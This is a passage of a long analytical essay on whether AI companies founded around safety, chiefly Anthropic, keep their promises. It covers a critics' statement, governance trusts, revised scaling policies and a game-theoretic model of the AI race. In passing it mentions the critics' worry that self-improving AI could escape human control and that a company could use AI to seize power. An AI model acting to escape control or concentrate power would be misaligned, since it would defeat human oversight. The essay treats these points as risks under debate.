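Defenders can answer that inventors have never needed a public vote to introduce things like the car or the printing press, and that governments can pass laws against what AI companies are doing if they dislike it. Holding back a technology that might cure diseases also imposes a decision on other people. But no carmaker's head of safety said that cars had a more than one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. The companies also accept much of the principle. Amodei has asked for binding regulation and OpenAI has argued that democratic governments should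 settle the rules, though both continue on their own authority in the meantime.

A law could supply the missing mandate. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Huamani reported. Congress could also supply it by voting to let the companies continue under supervision. That vote would largely meet the objection for Americans, but people in other countries would face the same risk without having had a vote.

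### Safety as a selling point

A reputation for safety is useful to an AI company whether or not the company deserves it. It attracts researchers who have a choice of employers, customers who want to avoid trouble, and politicians looking for advice. Outsiders can do little to check whether the reputation is deserved. Some sceptics think that even the companies' warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Coxon said his own warning was no "marketing stunt", which is plausible because he had just given up his shares.

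When Anthropic decided in February 2026 to loosen its safety framework, Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests, to show that it was "open for business". Nine months later, other critics accused it of still using its safety branding to win over investors. The two charges are hard to reconcile unless the company dropped its safety image for some audiences and kept it for others.

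A reputation for safety may also help a company shape the law. After Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that policymakers had wanted to see what the company's proposals would look like as legislation. He said Anthropic had shown it to a few congressional offices, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it. If legislators turn to Anthropic because they think of it as the safe company, it gets a chance to write a first draft that others then have to amend.

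The reputation may still be deserved. A carmaker can sell cars on their safety and also make safe cars, and it has more to lose than its competitors if its cars turn out to be dangerous. Anthropic's "race to the top" depends on safety being good for business. The company and its critics therefore agree that a reputation for safety is worth money, but disagree about whether customers can tell how safe the product is. Car buyers can consult independent crash tests, while AI buyers have much less evidence, which makes it easier for a company to profit from a reputation for safety without spending on safety.

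### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, its critics made several of these arguments in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It says that Anthropic uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, but has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and that people must reject its attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good.

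The Center for AI Safety organised the campaign against Anthropic, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), although it described itself as joining a coalition. The contact addresses on the campaign's website are the Center's own. In its announcement, the Center accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its promises to pause on its own, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

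The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) gives some of the evidence for the first charge. In 2023 a leaked investor presentation mentioned a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". In its 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies". The documents show that Anthropic has been pursuing something it calls dangerous. Anthropic argues that others would do it anyway, which could make its position consistent, though no less risky. Tegmark's comparison needs more support, since a company that warns about self-improvement isn't necessarily pursuing it more recklessly than one that keeps quiet.

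The signatories' word "quietly" also poorly describes the February change, which Anthropic published and Holden Karnofsky defended at length. The organisers write in a separate introduction on the campaign's website that Anthropic "uniquely" portrays itself as a safety company, but Safe Superintelligence does too.

About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the novelist Joanne Harris and a former prime minister of Nepal. A Fields Medal doesn't imply expertise in Anthropic's safety practices, but some signatories, including Soares and Geoffrey Irving, have worked on AI safety for years. Noah Giansiracusa, who had doubted Anthropic's call for a pause in June, also signed.

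Several signatories run or helped to found other AI businesses. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes free models that compete with Anthropic's. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs River AI. Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz run companies that make AI hardware. Hendrycks advised xAI when it launched in 2023. None of the signatories named on the website lists a current job at OpenAI or Google, Anthropic's largest rivals. Those with their own businesses may gain if Anthropic loses its reputation or its influence over regulation. That is a good reason to check their charges, and the same applies to Anthropic's promises, given its own interests.

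Anthropic has publicly answered its critics in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan ten days later that Anthropic had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center". The statement contradicts Hendrycks's suspicion about whose interests come first, but it doesn't address any of the three charges.

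### Where the critics disagree

According to Constantin, Hendrycks said that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything." Soares wants a worldwide halt. Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who also signed, had called Yudkowsky and Soares's book "deeply flawed" in *The Times Literary Supplement*. Émile Torres, another signatory, campaigns against the philosophies that inspired much of the AI safety movement.

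The four arguments also have different remedies. A real breakthrough in safety would satisfy some of the critics and leave others unmoved.

| Argument | Would a proven safety method answer it? | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build superintelligence safely | Yes | A halt that binds every company |
| The greater good excuses too much | Only partly, since a company could use a safe AI to seize power | Keeping any one company from dominating |
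| A small group has no mandate | No | A public decision, which could be to go ahead |
| Safety is a selling point | Yes, if outsiders could confirm it | Ignoring the label and inspecting the product |

Some of these remedies conflict. Spreading the technology among many builders, as supporters of open models would like, could keep a single company from dominating, but each additional builder makes a halt harder to enforce. Sceptics who regard talk of extinction as advertising think Anthropic exaggerates the danger, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the company greatly understates it, so a reader who finds both views half convincing can't combine them into one strong case.

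The signatories could agree because they only asked people to reject Anthropic's bid for power. They didn't name a safer company or propose a policy to replace Anthropic's. But in his own comments, Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, wanted Anthropic to stop work on self-improvement immediately and push for laws forcing its competitors to do the same. Accelerationists would presumably fight such laws. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, accelerationists would face one fewer company asking for regulation, and Soares would still have to stop all the other companies.

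## Whether founding aims survive money and competition

Soares and the accelerationists could at least agree that Anthropic had not lived up to its promises. Unlike a forecast of extinction, that charge can be partly checked against the historical record. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all made promises about safety and later had to choose between a promise and something they badly wanted.

Critics often fail to distinguish between three kinds of disappointment. A company breaks a promise if it acts against the promise while still claiming to be bound by it. It revises a promise openly if it announces the change before acting. And people sometimes hold a company to a promise it never made, because they mistook a hope or a private remark for a commitment. An honest company may have good reasons to revise a promise, but if the danger the promise was meant to prevent comes after the revision,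 the public is no safer than if the company had broken it.

### DeepMind's conditions

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for £400 million, the founders required Google to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics and safety board. The companies did not publish the terms, so outsiders know them mainly from later interviews and press reports.

The board achieved little, and nobody has since pointed to a decision that it changed. The founders then spent several years negotiating for something stronger, a separate legal structure closer to that of a non-profit, so that one corporation would not control AGI if DeepMind built it. Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because it lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year and Google paid for its staff and computers. Google's parent company had recently written off £1.1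 billion of DeepMind's debt. In 2023, with ChatGPT threatening Google's main business, Google merged DeepMind with its other large AI laboratory.

In 2018 Google publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 objecting to Google's contracts with armed forces, and in February 2025 Google openly dropped the promise. The post announcing its new principles, co-written by Hassabis, argued that democracies should lead in AI. Without the contract, it is impossible to judge whether Google also broke the private promise on military use it made in 2014.

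Hassabis, a founder who worried about human extinction, now runs Google's main AI research, which gives him more say over a frontier developer than he had in 2014. But he has that say as an employee, whereas the independence he sought would have protected DeepMind's aims even if Google had replaced him.

### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit so that it would have no owner. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI alone would decide which projects qualified, and it has never invoked the clause.

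By 2019 OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give. It created a for-profit subsidiary, capped what investors could earn from it, and left the non-profit's board in charge of everything. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and many times that amount later.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The board gave way within five days and reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

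The evidence is mixed on whether this was a fight between safety and profit, as people often describe it. The directors' stated complaint was about honesty. A law firm that OpenAI hired afterwards concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, though OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. The directors' motives matter less here than their inability to enforce the decision. They had an undisputed legal right to dismiss the chief executive for almost any reason, but the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them. Many of the staff also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

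Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student there, think such arrangements tend to backfire, which they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". As Gioino explains, Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000 and let independent directors protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Investors and several American states punished Unilever, which then overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights, the outcome they had tried to prevent. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman has outlasted the directors who cared about safety.

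Fried and Reiter count only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic as having tried such guardians, so there are just three cases to compare. The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened without the guardians. OpenAI's directors might have done better if they had explained themselves more clearly to the public or chosen a successor the staff trusted.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured, whereas the Charter had made no numerical promises.

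The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to giving it the promised share.

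OpenAI promised the computing power to a particular effort, Superalignment, which it then closed, and it published no figures to show that safety research got the resources anyway. This is probably the clearest case of a broken promise in these companies' histories, although OpenAI could say in its defence that it had four years to deliver the computing power and that other teams continued the research. The promise failed without a crisis. Managers who have too few chips must refuse somebody, and they could not use the chips they gave to Superalignment for the next product.

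### OpenAI becomes an ordinary company, almost

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It also removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint every director, and Gioino reports that its safety committee can veto decisions related to safety.

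On paper, that is a good deal of control. Fried doubts that it means much in practice, because Altman selected the current directors and nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. He also expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for looser terms if its structure puts off investors when it sells shares to the public. He is less concerned that OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement, since the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety.

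OpenAI's directors failed to overrule its chief executive in 2023, when staff threatened to join Microsoft. In 2025, two state attorneys general made the company change its restructuring plan, and such a threat could not have stopped them. The attorneys general had this power only because OpenAI began as a charity, so the founders' choice of legal form had a lasting effect, though perhaps not the one they intended.

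Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given money. He owned a competing AI company and might have gained a good deal by winning. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them, but on 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk. The verdict settles his legal claims, but not the broader question of whether OpenAI has kept to the spirit of its founding announcement.

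### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and had led the Superalignment team, so he knew better than most how such safeguards fail. Yet, as Fried and Reiter point out, he gave his next company no independent guardians. Safe Superintelligence relies on its founders' intentions and on having nothing to sell. One of the three founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025. Sutskever took over as chief executive and kept the company independent after Meta reportedly tried to buy it, which is some evidence of commitment. He has also said that he may release systems gradually, because people need to see powerful AI to take it seriously. That would openly revise the plan to build superintelligence before selling anything. The company has published no safety framework, so there is little else to judge its conduct against.

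### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. Its certificate of incorporation from that year, quoted in Willison (2026), stated that its purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The stated purpose binds the directors only loosely, because they must balance it against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects, and the law does not set how much weight each should get. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue if they think the directors have got the balance wrong.

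The founders therefore added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special share that lets them elect directors. The trust was to choose one of the five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees elect their own successors.

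By October 2026 the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. This left the trust without a majority, because it had chosen only three of the six remaining directors. The others were Dario and Daniela Amodei and a representative of the investors. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties, so he would have decided any vote during the vacancy in which the trust's three directors opposed the other three.

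Anthropic changed the rest of the structure for its listing. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026) explains them in more detail in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | At most 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
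| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of that vote, including elections for the seats the trust does not fill |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

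By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders own only about a tenth of the company, but their single F share carries more votes than all the public's shares combined. They keep it even if each founder gives away almost all of their stock. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the public vote, and it lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

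This arrangement protects Anthropic fairly well from one of the dangers that worried its founders. Shareholders who want faster profits cannot vote out the management and, according to a warning in the prospectus, will generally be unable to affect any outcome. The arrangement offers much less protection against the founders themselves changing their minds.

The trust is supposed to deal with that, but its powers are narrow. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They can choose directors and give advice, but they could not forbid Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model. They would have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them before the release.

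The trustees would also have to recognise the danger. The first trustees, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, who left for a government post the following year. In October 2026 there were four trustees, with the fifth seat empty: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Independence may matter more than technical knowledge if the trustees take good advice, but Mowshowitz has a point when he writes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety.

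Who can abolish the trust matters as much as who sits on it. In June, Gioino reported that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could abolish it and remove its directors. Fried approved of this "kill switch", arguing that trustees who fear dismissal will not push the company into a disaster like OpenAI's. But loops found no such power in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published as of 7 October. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

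If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while the staff want it to. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety, but they too hold shares, and a fight that halved the company's value would cost many of them a lot of money.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stronger protection against theft and misuse for more capable models. If a model's abilities outran the protections, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The company also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". The essay recalls that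 the promise was popularly compared to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the sirens.

The policy did change the company's behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of protection, although it had not established that the model needed that level. The company paid for extra security and accepted that its filters would sometimes block harmless requests.

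However, the policy never bound Anthropic very firmly. The board could amend it, and the October 2024 version already allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections.

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its commitments in the third version of its safety policy, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strong protections at the highest levels are now in the second group. Anthropic says it would delay a model if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

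Suppose a new model could help a small group make a biological weapon, the protections will take six months to build, and a rival is one month behind. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop. Under the 2026 policy, it may decide that it has no significant lead and carry on. If the rival were a year behind, both versions would favour a delay. The revision therefore removed the promise to stop in a close race, which is where people most wanted it.

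Anthropic gave the same two reasons as Karnofsky, the strict security requirements and the futility of pausing alone, and added two more. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had also hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, but governments had become more hostile to regulation.

These are serious reasons, and Anthropic may well be right about pausing alone. But it also had competitors in 2023 and could have made the same argument then. The main change was that the company now expected to reach the dangerous levels soon, so the timing seems to reflect the prospect of having to pause more than new knowledge about AI.

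Anthropic made this revision openly, publishing the new text and its reasons, and it had not yet trained a model that the old rule forbade. Keeping the promise on its website while quietly interpreting it away would have been worse. Still, the episode is strong evidence that outsiders should treat such promises as forecasts of a company's behaviour rather than guarantees, if the company can release itself from a commitment when it starts to constrain it.

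### The dispute with the Defense Department

The best evidence in Anthropic's favour came the same week. The company had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and the military used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

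After Amodei refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to hostile countries. The label threatened much more than a single contract, because it could have stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

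Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. The breach with the administration later eased somewhat. A photograph accompanying Lichtenberg's article shows Amodei outside the White House on 29 September with Trump and other AI executives, after a meeting on AI.

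Anthropic kept its promise by not signing, even though this was expensive and its opponent could do it great harm. That counts against the view that its principles are only marketing. Marketing remains a possible explanation, since the publicity brought Claude a surge of new users, but nobody could have counted on that to outweigh a government blacklist.

The dispute is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would stop building a dangerous model, because the two limits restricted only what a customer could do with Claude. They did not require Anthropic to delay training its next model or to let a rival get ahead. A company could keep its limits on surveillance and weapons and still yield to competitive pressure, as Anthropic roughly did in February 2026.

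### A public company

The listing in November 2026 gave Anthropic more to lose if it stopped developing AI. The company was worth about $4 billion when it published its first scaling policy and about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the Nasdaq. Daniela Amodei told the audience there that Anthropic was "an unusual company", largely because it put safety first. It now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

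Anthropic's finances put pressure on it to keep training new models. By Mowshowitz's count, it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. That is about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion. The commitments make sense only if the company keeps growing very fast, which it can hardly do if it stops training new models for long. In 2023, it had promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause.

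The company could still pause for a few months, though this would be painful. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing and had made a profit in the first half of the year. Because the founders have control, angry shareholders could not force it to resume. A pause of several years would probably mean breaking contracts and losing many of its staff.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and the company has put about 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. These commitments weaken the charge that the founders are simply greedy, but they don't remove the incentive to keep growing, since a founder who plans to give billions to good causes also has a reason to want the shares to rise.

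Mowshowitz found that the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company that meant to stop at a critical moment would have good reason to tell investors so plainly, if only to keep them from suing when it stopped.

### Samin's charges

A year before the listing, the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin argued that Anthropic was untrustworthy and that its staff should regard it as a normal company in the AI race. He conceded that other frontier companies were worse. Some of his evidence comes from people he does not name, and nobody else can check it. The rest concerns documents and public statements and varies a good deal in strength.

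Samin's best evidence is about the scaling policy. The 2023 version committed Anthropic to plan for a pause and to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic later removed both commitments, and Samin found no mention of the removals in the announcements or the lists of changes. Anthropic acknowledged one removal in the following version but attributed it to the wrong revision. A week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its promise to protect the model from theft by its own employees.

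Karnofsky's general reply, that the policy always allowed for revision, answers the complaint that Anthropic had no right to make these changes, but not the complaint about silence. A company that asks the public to rely on a document has to point out when it deletes something important from it. Two of these revisions were not made openly, so the critics who called the company's retreat "quiet" have a better case here than with the 2026 version.

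Samin is also right about Anthropic's severance agreements. Some departing employees had to promise not to criticise the company or reveal the promise. OpenAI abandoned a similar practice in May 2024 after a public outcry. Anthropic responded only in July, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, disclosed that it did the same. Sam McCandlish, one of the founders, said the practice conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He added that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his explicitly said he could not. Anthropic had broken no published promise, but it had stopped the people who knew most about its safety work from speaking freely, and its explanation was inaccurate.

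The charges about lobbying are harder to judge. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that he favoured compulsory testing and audits. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made large developers write safety plans and let the state sue them for unsafe practices before any disaster occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to limit such lawsuits to catastrophes that had happened or were imminent. It argued that the field was too young for detailed rules, and that even its own policy had proved full of ambiguities when first applied. The legislature adopted most of the company's requests. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Anthropic never formally endorsed it, and the governor vetoed it.

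Samin sees this as an attempt to kill the bill while seeming to support it. The public letters also fit a company that wanted a weaker law and got one. On either reading, they are hard to reconcile with Amodei's testimony. In Anthropic's defence, it supported SB 53, a narrower California transparency law, in 2025 and has since asked for binding rules. Samin also correctly points out that Jack Clark, another founder, was wrong to warn that fines under New York's RAISE Act were "a real risk to smaller companies", because the bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, called the remark misleading.

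The most famous charge is that Anthropic promised never to advance the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor, believed after talks with Amodei that this was the company's policy. The writer Gwern Branwen had a similar impression from a conversation in October 2022, that Anthropic would build the best models for research but release only the second best. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than every competitor on most common tests.

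Employees have since said that holding back was a strategy at the time and never a commitment. No public document contradicts them. In 2023 the company explained why it had delayed the first Claude, but didn't promise to do the same again. That year it also told prospective investors that it planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Listeners seem to have inferred a promise that wasn't made, though that doesn't entirely clear Amodei. If several well-informed people left separate conversations with the same false impression, and that impression helped the company raise money and recruit staff, he had a duty to correct it.

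Samin also objects that Anthropic's legal purpose was always to develop advanced AI, not to make sure that AI goes well. He reads too much into the wording, because a company can "responsibly" develop something by pausing. But the founders wrote that purpose before they had large investors or a product to protect, and it contains no promise to stay behind the frontier or to stop, so there was no such promise for money and competition to weaken.

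## Whether safety-founded builders slow the race or speed it

The belief that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier mattered because a careful company that takes the lead may make its rivals hurry. Amodei hopes that such a company will make its rivals more careful. Both effects can happen at once, and people who agree on what OpenAI and Anthropic did still disagree about which is larger.

### A model of the race

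*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition could lead teams to neglect safety as n of them race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned an ability, c, between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, however careful the losers were.

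The variable μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety. The last variable is enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. With e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

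In an example with two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, neither team knows its own or the other's ability, and both start at complete safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, which is 1 at this stage, so the team gains 0.01. Its risk of causing a disaster if it wins also rises by 0.01, but it wins only half the time, so it loses 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, at s = 0.5, where the risk of disaster is 50%. In general, with n teams, s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

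The risk also depends on what the teams know about one another, as the model's formulas show for a few cases.

| Race | No team knows any abilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

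Less enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When everyone's ability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, so a leader that is only slightly ahead takes almost no precautions. This supports Amodei's claim that a long lead can improve safety, but it also shows that a short lead does little to improve it.

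Every team in the model has the same motives. To represent a safety-founded newcomer, suppose instead that one team always chooses complete safety and the others know this, with μ and e still at 1 and abilities unknown. An ordinary team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, so the risk is zero. If the careful team joins it, the ordinary team lowers its safety to about 0.82 and wins two times in three, so the risk rises to 12% even though the newcomer takes no risks itself. If two ordinary teams are already racing, the careful team's arrival leaves the risk at almost exactly 50%, because it wins only about 4% of the time. A third ordinary team would have raised the risk to 67%. The effect of a safety-founded builder therefore depends heavily on when it joins and whether it stays careful under pressure.

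The model leaves out most of what Anthropic hopes to achieve. In it, no team can teach another a precaution that slows it down less, persuade a legislature or decide to stop. The outcome doesn't depend on when AI arrives, so the model omits the harm of having less time to prepare. A team in the model can always make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, whereas Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for making a superintelligence safe. The model also treats every precaution as slowing a team down, though some safety research has made products better.

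### How new builders affected their rivals

When OpenAI started in 2015, the best-known group trying to build AGI was DeepMind, which Google owned. Altman had written to Musk that May that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which came out in Musk's lawsuit, shows that the founders meant to compete from the start. In the model's terms, this was the more dangerous time to join the race, because the leader had few serious rivals.

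The best evidence of acceleration comes from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not let the public use it freely, partly because it worried about false answers and its reputation. Less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

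Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Anthropic was holding back Claude at the time. If the report is right, a careful competitor made a rival move faster without releasing anything, as in the adapted model.

Safety research helped to make ChatGPT popular and made AI much easier to sell. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Legg and Dario Amodei, showed that an AI system could learn a task from people's judgements of which of two attempts was better. They wanted a way to teach goals that nobody could write down precisely. OpenAI later used the method on language models, and people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

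Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that simpler methods would have produced almost as good a product and that companies would have developed this one anyway as they came to need it. That is plausible, though he is judging his own research. Several of Anthropic's founders bear more responsibility for speeding the race, because at OpenAI they helped build GPT-3 and worked on the 2020 research showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Those results gave every company a reason to spend heavily on larger models.

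New builders also brought new money into AI. OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence each attracted at least $1 billion in pledges or investment before releasing anything. Some of this would have gone to other AI companies, so the totals overstate how much money the new builders added. But Google invested billions in Anthropic while building its own models, and so helped fund a competitor it then had to keep up with.

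### What rivals copied

The strongest example of restraint is Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022. Only the company's own account supports the motive, but the delay is fairly clear, and Anthropic lost the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. Its decision probably delayed the industry's rush by six months at most. OpenAI, which was also founded around safety, then started that rush by releasing ChatGPT. This suggests that one company's restraint achieves little unless the others share it.

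Safety frameworks spread further. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had developed the basic idea, and the British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its own summit in 2023. Still, rivals would have found it harder to call the idea impractical once a competitor had adopted it.

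Other developers also copied the loopholes in Anthropic's safety framework. In April 2025 OpenAI followed Anthropic in allowing itself to relax its requirements if a rival lacked equivalent protections. Frameworks with such clauses protect the public only as well as the least careful company does.

Some companies have matched their competitors' expensive precautions as well as their published rules. Two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological misuse, OpenAI added similar protections to its ChatGPT agent. Neither company had firm evidence that its model needed them. This fits the idea of a race to the top, but it would also be expected if both companies' models were becoming dangerous at about the same time.

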